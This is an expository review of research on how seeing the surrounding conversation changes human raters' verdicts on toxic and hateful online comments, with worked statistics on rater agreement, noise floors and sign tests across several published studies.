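# How conversational context changes human verdicts on harmful text

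## Messages, context and verdicts

Online platforms, researchers and developers of language models rely on people to judge which messages are toxic, hateful or unsafe. These people usually see each message without the conversation it came from, which would sometimes have changed their answer. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*. A moderator who reads only "Keep the hell out" will probably call it toxic, but anyone who has also read the previous message, "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?", will see that it is a harmless answer.

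Context can also make a message look worse. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) give the example of the Reddit comment "Found the short guy!", which counts as neutral on its own. It was a reply to a man who had said he was of average height and told taller people to pay for a better seat if their size was a problem. In that context, the comment disparages short men, and Yu and colleagues class it as hate.

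A *judge* is the person or system that labels a message, and a *rater* is a human judge. The message being judged is the *target*, and the message directly before it in the conversation is the *parent*. *Context* is whatever the judge sees besides the target. Raters give an *isolated verdict* when they see the target alone and an *in-context verdict* when they also see some stated context. If the two verdicts differ, the target has a *changed verdict*.

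Xenos and colleagues also measure the size of the difference. The *context sensitivity* of a target is the share of raters who call it harmful in isolation minus the share who call it harmful in context, so it is negative when context makes the message look worse. One commenter in their data replied to "Oh Don you are soooo predictable." with "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale." Of the raters who saw only the reply, 36.6% found it toxic, compared with 80% of those who saw both messages, so its context sensitivity is −43.4 percentage points.

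### How raters produce a label

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, describe the usual procedure in more detail than most papers do. To find personal attacks among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, they drew about 38,000 comments at random. Only about 1% of those were attacks, so they added some 78,000 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. They tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which people agreed most: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" Raters first took a ten-question test, and anyone who scored below 70% could not continue. The researchers also mixed more test questions in with the real ones. At least ten people labelled each comment.

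The ten raters' answers still have to be combined into one label. The common rule is to take the majority, so a comment that seven of ten raters consider an attack is labeled an attack. The alternative is to keep the share, here 0.7, which preserves the difference between a comment that six raters consider an attack and one that all ten do. Wulczyn and colleagues found that classifiers trained on shares predicted even the majority label better than classifiers trained on majority labels. The choice of rule also affects what counts as a changed verdict. If nine of ten raters condemn a message in isolation and six of ten condemn it in context, the share falls from 0.9 to 0.6 but the majority label stays the same.

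Few projects can afford ten raters per message. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text and found that 13 relied on a single rater per message at some stage. Reported rater counts can also differ for the same collection. Xenos and colleagues drew on Civil Comments, a collection of nearly two million comments from news sites, and report ten raters per comment. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, count four for 66% of the comments they use from that collection.

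Datasets also differ in how they handle disagreement between raters. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 48 datasets took a simple majority, 27 brought in extra raters, and eight settled disputes in meetings. Nine discarded disputed messages, which is a poor policy for studying context because ambiguous messages are the kind that a parent message might clarify.

Raters also receive written guidelines, which can be prescriptive or descriptive. Prescriptive guidelines are meant to get every rater to apply the same reading of the rule, so disagreement counts as error. Under descriptive guidelines, raters report their own views, so a majority label discards part of what the researchers set out to collect. Neither kind can replace a missing conversation. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) told raters to consider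 the context in which words appeared and warned that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful, but the raters saw only the tweet. Some apparently missed even the context within it, labelling as hate a tweet that asked why nobody was boycotting a team with a racist name.

### What toxic, abusive and hateful mean

The labels have no settled definitions. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, the source paper for Civil Comments, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) define toxicity by its effect on a reader, as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" that would make someone want to leave a conversation. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) gave their raters a definition of abusive language based more on wording: "strongly impolite, rude or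 hurtful language using profanity" that debases someone or something or shows intense emotion. Davidson and colleagues count text as hate speech only if it expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is intended to demean, humiliate or insult its members.

These differences can change the verdict on a message. Yu and colleagues count as hate any attack on an individual or a group that aims to vilify, humiliate or incite hatred, so the joke about the short guy qualifies. The raters for *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (2019) used Facebook's definition at the time, a direct attack on people over characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. That list does not include height, so a rater could read the same parent comment, understand the joke in the same way, and still decide it was not hate speech.

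Raters have trouble keeping the categories apart. Founta and colleagues began with separate labels for offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying, found that raters confused them, and merged offensive and aggressive into abusive. They dropped cyberbullying because raters hardly ever chose it and its definition requires repeated hostility, which a single tweet cannot show.

Researchers do not always define their terms. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 23 report no definition and 71 borrow one from earlier work. Most accounts treat context as evidence about a property that the message already has. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) make a more radical proposal in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*. They hold that toxicity belongs to the whole event, and that a message is toxic when an audience perceives a breach of its norms and suffers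 stress as a result. An obscene insult in Chinese therefore scores low if it is sent to someone who cannot read Chinese. They accept that consequence, but a moderator who cares about the sender's intent may not.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually judge the quality of labels by how far raters agree. Percentage agreement is the simplest statistic: the share of pairs of raters who gave a message the same label, averaged over messages. It flatters raters when one label is very common. If hardly any messages are toxic, two people who read nothing and always answer "not toxic" agree perfectly. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

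κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Calculating it requires an assumption about how often people would agree by chance. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had three people label each of 8,018 tweets as abusive or not, and reported 85.6% agreement. They used the free-marginal version of kappa, which treats the two labels as equally likely, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.856 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.71.

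Other versions of kappa estimate chance agreement from how often raters use each label. If raters call one message in ten abusive, two people who answer at random in that proportion agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the same 85.6% agreement yields a kappa of only 0.2. The kappa of 84% that Xenos and colleagues report is also free-marginal, and most of their messages were not toxic either, so it is weak evidence that their raters agreed beyond chance.

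Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues chose it because it can be used when raters have each labelled a different set of messages. Their alpha was 0.45, even after they had tested raters and wordings. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, report 0.72 for raters without context and 0.70 for raters with it, on 123 comments. Yu and colleagues follow a convention that counts 0.6 or more as substantial agreement. To reach that threshold, they removed the least competent rater, recalculated alpha, and then removed the next, so their alpha describes only the raters who remained.

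High agreement does not show that raters have understood a message. Ten raters who all missed the question about the film could still give the same verdict.

### Kinds of context

Xenos and colleagues count as context any information that helps a reader understand the meaning and intention of a post, and they point out that this definition is broad. For example, an actor in a play about a murder speaks lines that might be criminal elsewhere. No experiment can show raters all such information. A *paired study* gives raters the same targets in two conditions, alone and with some chosen piece of context. The choices made in four such studies of online comments are listed below.

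| Kind of context | What it can reveal | Which of the four studies showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | The question or insult that the target answers | All four |
| Earlier thread | A joke or quarrel that began several messages back | Menini and colleagues |
| Title of the discussion | The topic, when the message does not name it | Pavlopoulos and colleagues |
| Speaker's identity and relationships | Whether a slur comes from an outsider or from a member of the group | None |
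| Setting | Whether the words belong to a play, a lecture or a workplace | None |
| Later replies | How the people addressed took the message | None |

So the evidence is mostly about the parent message. Xenos and colleagues and Yu and colleagues showed no other context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also showed the discussion's title. Menini and colleagues showed all the preceding tweets they could retrieve, but for 3,493 of their 8,018 targets they could retrieve only one.

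Studies show raters little context for practical reasons. Reading time costs money, and raters skip what they do not need. In early trials by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, raters who received more of the preceding comments tended to ignore them. The researchers then showed only the parent comment and the title, and required raters to say whether the parent was less toxic than the target comment, more toxic or equally toxic. Yu and colleagues displayed the parent first and held back the target for a few seconds. An in-context verdict therefore depends on the particular context shown, and a rater who knew the speakers might reach a different one.

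### Why the missing conversation matters

Automatic systems learn from these labels. Pavlopoulos and colleagues listed the ten public toxicity datasets they knew of in 2020, and the raters for seven of them had seen no context. None of the English datasets included both labels made in context and the text of the parent comment, so a classifier could not learn from them how the parent comment affects the label. Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately gave their classifier only the text of the comment, partly so that Wikipedia's editors could test it with their own sentences and partly so that it would work on other sites. According to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), systems that consider the conversation are still not the norm.

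Perspective, Google's free service for scoring the toxicity of text, is the best-known product of this approach. It was trained on ratings from people who had not seen the parent comment. The service will run until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat it as measurement infrastructure that studies of online talk and tests of language models have both depended on.

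Language models are taking over the labelling, and they make their own errors. Yue and Vance looked at comments that human raters had called non-toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used second-person words four times or more, compared with 6% and 10% for a single human rater. Replies address people more often than opening comments do, so they are more exposed to this error. However, the Civil Comments raters judged each comment in isolation, so some of what Yue and Vance count as model mistakes could be messages that look worse when read with the comment they reply to.

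Chatbot developers also depend on these verdicts. Berezin and colleagues note that toxicity detectors now filter language models' training text and safeguard the models in use. A developer who trains a model to avoid unacceptable outputs also needs a person or another model to judge which outputs are unacceptable. From the output alone, the judge can't tell whether a reply such as "Yes, that dose is enough" reassures a patient or helps with a poisoning.

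Even when the judge sees the exchange, the verdict can still depend on how the harm is defined. In an experiment from *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), the model GPT-5.4 judged the same 392 conversations under six different definitions of each harm. The conversations came from HarmBench, a suite for testing how language models handle harmful requests. The definitions led to different labels in 3 to 20 cases per thousand for hate speech, and in 209 to 587 per thousand for non-violent crime, a category that ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacture.

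## Telling a changed verdict from ordinary disagreement

Two people who read the same message in the same conditions can disagree about whether it is toxic. Two panels can therefore reach different verdicts on a message even if the context affected nobody. To measure the effect of context, researchers have to work out how many verdicts would have differed anyway.

In symbols, with s for the share of raters who call the target harmful, context sensitivity is

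δ = s(isolated) − s(in context)

Each panel is a small sample of the people who might have judged the message, so the measured δ is usually a rough estimate. Suppose 30% of all possible raters would call a message harmful, with or without its context. The true δ is then zero, but with three raters per panel, the standard error of the estimate is about 37 percentage points.

### Net change, gross change and changes in score

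The *net change* is the difference between the share of messages that the in-context panels call harmful and the share that the isolated panels call harmful. The *gross change* is the share of messages whose majority label differs between the two conditions. A rise is a message that only the in-context panel calls harmful, and a fall is one that only the isolated panel calls harmful. Rises and falls both add to the gross change, but they offset each other in the net change.

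Pavlopoulos and colleagues had two panels of three raters judge the same 250 randomly chosen Wikipedia comments. The totals they report, together with their nine rises and four falls, are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Toxic in context | Not toxic in context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic in isolation | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Not toxic in isolation | 9 | 230 | 239 |
| Total | 16 | 234 | 250 |

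The number of comments labelled toxic went up by five, a net change of 2 percentage points. But 13 comments changed label, so the gross change was 5.2%. The net change would have been zero if nine comments had gained the toxic label and nine had lost it.

If researchers publish only the totals, readers can work out only a wide range for the number of labels that changed. Menini and colleagues report that 1,472 of their 8,018 tweets were labeled abusive in isolation and 800 in context. The total fell by 672, so at least that many labels (8.4%) changed. If no tweet was labeled abusive in both conditions, 2,272 labels (28%) changed.

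Some researchers also count every message whose score changed at all (δ ≠ 0). This count is much larger because a single rater can change a score. Xenos and colleagues found that the score changed for 33.9% of the 10,000 comments they studied. When they reduced each score to toxic or not toxic, the label changed for only 5.3%.

If the panels are the same size and come from the same pool of raters, ordinary disagreement is equally likely to raise or lower a score. These rises and falls tend to cancel out in the net change, but they add to the gross change and the share of changed scores.

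### The noise floor

The *noise floor* is the rate of changed verdicts to expect between two panels that saw the same thing. A simple model gives an idea of its size. Suppose each rater independently calls a message harmful with probability p. All three members of a panel do so with probability p³, and exactly two do so with probability 3p²(1 − p). The probability that the majority calls the message harmful is the sum of these:

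q = 3p² − 2p³

A second panel also has probability q of saying "harmful". The verdict changes if one panel says "harmful" and the other does not. This can happen in two ways, each with probability q(1 − q), so the probability of a changed verdict is 2q(1 − q).

| Chance that one rater says "harmful" (p) | Chance that a majority of three does (q) | Chance that two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
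| 0.1 | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 33.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

A few ambiguous messages can therefore produce most of the changed verdicts in a sample. Suppose p is 0.3 for 25 of 250 comments and everyone agrees about the other 225. Even if context has no effect, an average of 8.5 verdicts will change, or 3.4% of the sample, and most attempts will produce between 4 and 13 changes. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found 13 changed verdicts, which is at the upper end of that range but would be about average if the sample had 40 such comments. Nobody knows how many of their comments were ambiguous.

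Two larger panels are less likely to disagree by chance, except on messages that divide people evenly. If each rater has a 30% chance of calling a message harmful, two panels of five disagree 27% of the time and two panels of 25 only about 3%. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who use a panel's combined rating should report the reliability of that rating as well as the agreement between individual raters. They collected 13 ratings of similarity in meaning for each of 353 word pairs, then repeated the process. Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. For averages, a formula can predict this gain from the reliability of single ratings. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no questions, which most studies of context use to reach their verdicts. Researchers can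 measure the reliability of a majority vote directly by repeating the whole panel.

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) came close to measuring how often hate speech verdicts change when conditions stay the same. They collected 25 labels for each of 1,580 posts, five from each of five English-speaking countries. For each post, they drew two random panels of five from the 25 labels and compared the majority verdicts, repeating this 100,000 times. The panels agreed on 81% of posts on average, so about 19% of verdicts changed. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary comments, because the researchers deliberately gathered many hateful posts and mixed raters from different countries. Even so, it is a useful baseline for their main result, which is that panels from two different countries disagreed on 21.2% of posts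 on average, only about two points more than random panels did.

Chance alone changes scores much more often than verdicts. Xenos and colleagues compared the share of raters who called a comment toxic in about ten isolated ratings with the share in five in-context ratings. If every rater has a 5% chance of calling a comment toxic, the probability that no one in either panel does so is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, and the two shares are then equal. They are also equal if one of the five and two of the ten call it toxic, which adds about 1.5%. In the remaining 52% of cases, the shares differ by chance. That is more than the 33.9% that Xenos and colleagues observed, so their figure alone is not evidence that context changed anyone's mind.

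Unequal panel sizes also affect the direction of the changes, because a panel of ten is more likely than a panel of five to include at least one person who objects. In the same example, the isolated share is higher in 31% of cases and lower in 21%, and the ratio approaches two to one as p approaches zero. Xenos and colleagues found that context lowered the score of 24.3% of comments and raised that of 9.6%, a ratio of about 2.5 to one. Panel size could explain much of that imbalance, but not all. If most comments had only four isolated ratings, however, as the count by Yue and Vance suggests, chance would produce rises and falls about equally often, and panel size would not explain the imbalance.

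For part of their analysis, Xenos and colleagues tried to exclude noise by counting a comment as context-sensitive only if δ exceeded the sum of the two panels' standard errors. But a unanimous panel has an estimated standard error of zero, which makes the threshold too easy to pass. For example, a comment passes with two toxic votes out of ten in isolation and none out of five in context. If each annotator has a 10% chance of voting toxic, with or without context, a panel of ten will cast two or more toxic votes while a panel of five casts none about 16% of the time. In a random sample of 250 comments, 17.2% passed the threshold.

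All these calculations assume that raters make independent errors, but some people are strict and others lenient on everything they label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that giving separate batches of items to separate sets of raters adds variance. On a toxicity dataset, accounting for this variance raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20. When one lenient group labels hundreds of messages, its errors are in the same direction, so they don't cancel out in the net change.

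### What else can differ between the two conditions

Ideally, context would be the only difference between the conditions in a paired study, but the choice of raters makes this difficult. Yu and colleagues had 375 people label comments in context and a separate 299 label them in isolation, so that nobody could remember the parent comment. If one group happened to be stricter, the difference would look like an effect of context. Removing the least competent raters could add to the problem, because the people who remained in the two groups may not have been alike.

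Using the same people removes differences in strictness between groups, but not all of the noise. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), annotators who repeated judgements in four language tasks were inconsistent about 25% of the time. A person who sees the same message twice may also remember their first answer. As a compromise, *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) used the same ten trained students to label 10,759 YouTube comments in both conditions, with two students per comment each time, but no student judged the same comment twice.

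*ConStance* (2017), a study of political stance in tweets, randomly spread each worker's 40 tweets over six conditions, each with different background information, so a strict worker affected all six conditions instead of just one. However, a rater who gets context for some messages may become more cautious about those without it.

The order of the rounds is another possible confound. Menini and colleagues and Ljubešić and colleagues both collected the in-context labels first. The isolated round followed about three months later in the first study and two weeks later in the second. The delay makes raters less likely to remember their answers, but they still had more experience when they gave the isolated labels. Beck found that raters became slightly less likely to call statements hateful or offensive as a task went on. If a similar drift continued between rounds, it could have contributed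 to Ljubešić and colleagues finding fewer unacceptable comments in the isolated round. It would not explain why the raters in Menini and colleagues' study found more abuse in that round. Having half the raters start with each condition would separate the effect of order from that of context.

Reusing old isolated labels is cheaper, but the instructions, platform and year may then differ from those used for the in-context labels. Menini and colleagues already had isolated labels from Founta and colleagues for all their tweets, but they collected new ones because the earlier project had adjusted its definitions as it went along. Xenos and colleagues kept the isolated labels that came with Civil Comments and collected new labels only for the in-context condition, using raters with high accuracy scores on the Appen platform. Ljubešić and colleagues rightly criticise that choice, because part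 of each δ may reflect the change of platform and raters.

Presenting the context can also change the task. The in-context raters in Pavlopoulos and colleagues' study had to compare the parent comment's toxicity with the target's, which may have made them more alert to toxicity in general. In the Slovenian study, students read whole threads in order in one round and randomly mixed comments from different threads in the other.

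The choice of messages determines which population the results describe. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to find comments that were likely to be context-sensitive, and 39.6% of the 250 comments it selected passed their threshold for context sensitivity, compared with 17.2% of randomly selected comments. Yu and colleagues searched Reddit for comments containing words from a list of hate words, and collected those comments and their replies. A rate from either selected sample is weak evidence of how often verdicts change across a whole platform.

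The problem is worse when researchers select messages by an earlier verdict made without context. Suppose each rater has a 0.3 chance of calling a message harmful, and a panel of three has already done so by majority vote. A second panel that sees the same text will judge 78% of such messages not harmful. If the second panel also saw the parent message, the researchers could easily attribute the change to context.

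### The sign test

The usual test for paired labels is the *sign test*, known in this setting as McNemar's test. It leaves out the messages whose label stayed the same and compares how many rose with how many fell. If the panels are otherwise alike and context has no effect, a changed verdict is as likely to be a rise as a fall. Of the 13 changed verdicts in the Wikipedia study, nine were rises. Thirteen coin tosses give nine or more heads 13% of the time, and a result at least that lopsided in either direction 27% of the time. So these labels are weak evidence that context tends to make Wikipedia comments look more toxic.

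Pavlopoulos and colleagues report a significant increase in toxic labels (p < 0.01). They used a one-sided Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which assumes two independent samples, but both panels judged the same comments. The test gives a p-value of about 0.16 when applied to 11 and 16 toxic labels out of 250, so they must have run it on other data, perhaps the individual ratings. Those ratings aren't independent either, because each comment has three in each condition.

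For larger counts, the test statistic is

(rises − falls)² / (rises + falls)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Ljubešić and colleagues found 62 pairs of labels that were violent in context and acceptable in isolation, and 23 that went the other way. The statistic is 17.9, which seems decisive. However, they compared both in-context labels of a comment with both isolated ones, so a single comment can supply four pairs. The comment "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" did exactly that, because both in-context raters called it violent and both isolated raters called it acceptable. If every comment had supplied four pairs, there would be only about 16 comments on one side and six on the other, and the two-sided probability would be about 5%.

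A significant sign test shows that more verdicts changed in one direction than in the other, but not how many changed because of context. If context led raters to switch 20 messages from harmless to harmful and 20 others from harmful to harmless, the test would detect no effect.

### Repeating the same condition

A *control arm* can show how many verdicts change when the context stays the same. Researchers would recruit two isolated panels and one in-context panel, all of the same size and from the same pool. The rate of changed verdicts between the two isolated panels is the noise floor. If the rate between an isolated panel and the in-context panel is clearly higher, context is the likely reason. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, recommend a similar comparison for agreement in general, interpreting it against a repetition of the same task instead of a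 fixed threshold such as 0.6.

None of the five paired studies of online comments, by Pavlopoulos, Menini, Xenos, Yu, Ljubešić and their colleagues, includes such a control, possibly because of the cost. A study would need roughly 2,000 comments, eight times as many as Pavlopoulos and colleagues used, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a changed-verdict rate of 5.2% from a floor of 3.4%. The best way to spend a budget may depend on the measure. In simulations from *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which compared two models with human judgements, adding raters per item helped most when the measure was the average error in scores, and adding items helped most when it was a count of which model won. *CASE-Bench*, a test of how context affects safety judgements about requests to language models, is unusual in using a power analysis to decide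 how many raters to recruit.

Existing data could supply part of the missing control. Where a comment has ten isolated ratings, as Xenos and colleagues report, researchers could split them at random into two panels of five and count how often the majorities differ, much as Lee and colleagues did. This would measure ordinary disagreement among the isolated raters, but not the effect of collecting the in-context ratings on a different platform.

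## How often verdicts change when raters see the conversation

Published estimates of how often context changes a verdict range from about 5% to 38% of comments. The low estimates come from random samples, in which most messages are so bland that nobody calls them harmful with or without context. The high estimate comes from Reddit comments that researchers found by searching for hate words. Every estimate also includes an unknown amount of ordinary disagreement among raters.

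### Random samples of comments

In the paired study by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 13 of 250 verdicts on Wikipedia comments (5.2%, 95% confidence interval about 3% to 9%) changed when raters saw the conversation. The nine rises and four falls are too few to establish a direction under the sign test.

The two panels gave the same verdict on 237 of the 250 comments, or 94.8%. With so few toxic labels, chance alone would produce 89.8% agreement, so kappa between the isolated and in-context verdicts is only about 0.49. The researchers report higher agreement among raters within a single condition, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.7, which gives a rough idea of how much verdicts vary when the context stays the same. If two panels in the same condition also agreed at 0.7, about eight verdicts would differ on average, and 13 or more would differ only about 5% of the time. The 13 differences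 observed are therefore some evidence that context changed the verdicts on a few comments, but this evidence is fragile because the alphas come from 123 comments, which probably included between one and eight toxic ones.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected labels for another 20,000 random Wikipedia comments. Raters saw 10,000 of them in isolation and a different 10,000 with the parent comment and the discussion's title. Panels of three called 59 of the first set toxic (0.6%) and 151 of the second (1.5%). If the verdicts were independent, the difference would be more than six standard errors. They aren't quite independent, because 286 people supplied all the isolated ratings and 196 people all the in-context ones. But differences between raters would have to increase the variance about tenfold to make the result non-significant. However, if the in-context raters again had to compare the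 parent's toxicity with the target's, that extra question may have contributed to the rise.

Nobody can count changed verdicts in this larger sample because no comment has both kinds of label, but the totals limit how many there could be. Both halves are random draws from the same discussions, so 10,000 comments judged both ways should produce about 59 toxic labels in isolation and 151 in context. Between 92 and 210 verdicts would then change, which would put the rate for ordinary Wikipedia comments between 0.9% and 2.1%, well below 5.2%.

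The two samples differ because raters in the small study used the toxic label much more often. They called 11 of 250 comments (4.4%) toxic in isolation, seven times the rate in the large sample. At the large sample's rate, they would have called only one or two toxic. The comments in the small sample were shorter, averaging 100 characters instead of 161, and only 23 people labelled them in isolation and 19 in context. Neither fact clearly explains the difference. Pavlopoulos and colleagues regard the larger sample as the better guide to how much of the conversation is toxic, and it is probably also the better guide to how many verdicts change.

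When only 1% or 2% of verdicts change, the change can easily be noise. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), two people independently labelled each of 14,604 Instagram messages as harassment or not, and both saw the ten messages before it. They agreed 97.2% of the time, so about 400 messages received different labels even though both people had read the same context. Harassment was rare, making up 41 of the 7,528 messages in the final, filtered dataset. Panels of three would usually disagree less often than two individuals, but this disagreement shows why a low rate of changed verdicts needs a control. The evidence for an effect on Wikipedia is the one-sided rise from 59 to 151, which random disagreement would not produce.

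The other large random sample is the set of 10,000 news comments from Xenos and colleagues. About a third of the comments received different toxicity scores with and without context, but chance alone could change at least that many scores. The toxic or not-toxic label changed for 5.3% of comments, which is a more useful figure. Pairs of raters who saw the context disagreed about a comment's label 8% of the time. If raters who saw comments in isolation disagreed equally often, the noise floor (the share of labels that would change even if context had no effect) depends on how the disagreement was spread over the comments and how many people rated each one in isolation. The table below shows the noise floor in four possible cases, counting ties as toxic.

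| Comments that divide raters | Changed verdicts, ten isolated raters and five in context | Changed verdicts, four isolated raters and five in context |
|---|---|---|
| 19% of comments, each with a 30% chance of a toxic vote | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 25% of comments, each with a 20% chance of a toxic vote | 2.2% | 5.4% |

So ordinary disagreement could produce a figure of 5.3%. The table covers both reported counts of isolated raters, ten and four, but some comments had many more. The isolated share of 36.6% for the "tattle tale" reply is possible only with at least 30 raters.

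The rule for ties also affects the direction of the changes. Yue and Vance call a comment toxic if at least half of its raters do, so a panel of four needs two toxic votes and a panel of five needs three. If each rater has a 30% chance of voting toxic, the four isolated raters will call the comment toxic 35% of the time and the five in-context raters 16%. Changes from toxic to not toxic would then outnumber the opposite changes by almost three to one, even if nobody paid attention to the parent comment. Xenos and colleagues report that the labels, like the scores, fell in toxicity more often than they rose. If they used the same rule for ties, part of that trend comes from the rule.

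Large changes in verdicts were rare. Xenos and colleagues collected in-context ratings for two further sets of 250 comments, one random and one that a model had selected as likely to depend on context. The share of toxic votes did not move by more than 70 percentage points for any comment in either set.

Even a small number of changed labels can affect conclusions about a platform. Yue and Vance measured how much more often replies to toxic comments are toxic than replies to other comments. For the comments that Xenos and colleagues had relabelled, this ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36 when raters could see the parent comment. Some of that increase could come from the rater panels rather than from context. In the full collection, the ratio was 1.63 with one rater per comment and 2.39 with all of them, so the number of raters affects this statistic almost as much as context appears to.

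### Samples rich in hate

The highest estimate comes from Yu and colleagues, who did not sample at random because they wanted enough counter-speech to study. They started from a list of 1,726 hate words, removed the ambiguous ones, and searched Reddit for comments containing the rest. They paired each comment they found with the comment before it and with each of its replies, treating the earlier comment in each pair as the parent and the later one as the target. This produced 6,846 pairs from 416 discussions. Five people labelled each target as hate, counter-hate (the label for counter-speech) or neutral, both with and without the parent comment. The researchers combined the five answers, giving more weight to raters they estimated, using a statistical model, to be more competent.

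The next table shows, for each in-context label, what the isolated raters had called the same comments.

| Label in context | Hate in isolation | Counter-hate in isolation | Neutral in isolation | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Counter-hate | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% | 73.8% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% | 17.8% |

In context, 28% of the targets were hate, 23% counter-hate and 49% neutral. Weighting the last column by these shares gives 37.6%, which matches the 38.3% in the paper's conclusion apart from rounding. Most judgements changed only among comments labelled counter-hate in context, although the abstract states that judgements change "for most comments". More than half of the counter-hate comments had looked neutral in isolation. For example, "The poor mail carrier in that neighborhood doesn't deserve that" seems a stray remark until the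 reader learns that it answers someone who wanted to defecate in a woman's mailbox.

Yu and colleagues reverse the direction of the changes in their table. They write that 34.2% of comments perceived as hate, and 55.1% of those perceived as counter-hate, become neutral when raters see the parent. According to the table's headings, these comments were neutral in isolation and became hate or counter-hate in context. The arithmetic supports the headings. If the rows showed the labels given in isolation, the 23% share of counter-hate in context would be a weighted average of 8.4%, 26.2% and 8.1%. For that average to be 23%, more than four-fifths of the comments would have to be labelled counter-hate in isolation, and the share of hate in context could then not reach 28%.

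The correct reading also reverses the apparent effect of context. Raters who saw the parent comment were more likely to find that a comment took a side. The shares imply that raters judged about 62% of the comments neutral in isolation, compared with 49% in context. Counter-hate rose from about 12% to 23%, and hate from about 25% to 28%.

These changes are too frequent to be only noise, unless the raters were much less reliable than Yu and colleagues report. The isolated and in-context labels match for 62% of comments, compared with about 40% expected by chance, so kappa is about 0.37. Agreement within a condition was higher. Yu and colleagues removed the weakest raters until alpha reached 0.6, and 4,751 of the pairs reached that level. If two panels in the same condition agreed at 0.6 on every comment, about 24% of labels would differ. If they agreed at 0.6 on those 4,751 pairs and no better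 than chance on the other 2,095, about 35% would differ. Both estimates are below the 38% that differed between conditions, and they are probably too high, because the combined label of five people is usually more reliable than one person's. The weak point in this comparison is the filtering, since an alpha of 0.6 measures agreement only among the raters who were left.

*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) also used a sample with a lot of harmful content, 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. Its raters saw a different kind of context, the title and image of the post that each comment directly replied to. The researchers split the comments into three batches of 500 and gave one to raters grouped by gender, one to raters grouped by age, and one to raters grouped by political orientation. Three people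 from each group labelled each comment in isolation, and three others labelled it in context. The majority verdicts for two of the batches were as follows.

| Raters | Toxic in isolation | Toxic in context |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Men | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Left-leaning | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Politically central | 23.4% | 31.0% |
| Right-leaning | 10.2% | 4.8% |

Only the right-leaning raters found fewer comments toxic in context. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters was 17 points in isolation and 30 in context, much larger than the effect of context within any group. Researchers who don't balance their two panels politically could therefore mistake a political difference for an effect of context.

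These totals imply that at least 4% to 8% of verdicts changed in each group, but there are reasons to doubt that raters read the comments differently. Madhyastha and colleagues first asked raters whether the sample as a whole was toxic. In context, the sample included the title and image as well as the comment, so raters could label an innocuous comment toxic because of an offensive picture. Raters also often disagreed with each other. In the batch grouped by politics, two people who saw the same comment gave different answers 40% of the time in isolation and 45% of the time in context. When the researchers counted only high-confidence answers, the increase disappeared for women (47.8% in isolation and 46.9% in context) and almost disappeared for men (43.2% and 43.6%), but it persisted for left-leaning and central raters.

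### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 5% and 38% comes from the number of labels. Raters in the studies of Wikipedia and news comments chose between two labels, toxic and not toxic. Raters in Yu and colleagues' study chose among hate, neutral and counter-hate, so a move from neutral to counter-hate counts as a change even though neither label condemns the message. Merging neutral and counter-hate into a single "not hate" label lowers the rate of changed verdicts from 38% to 21%.

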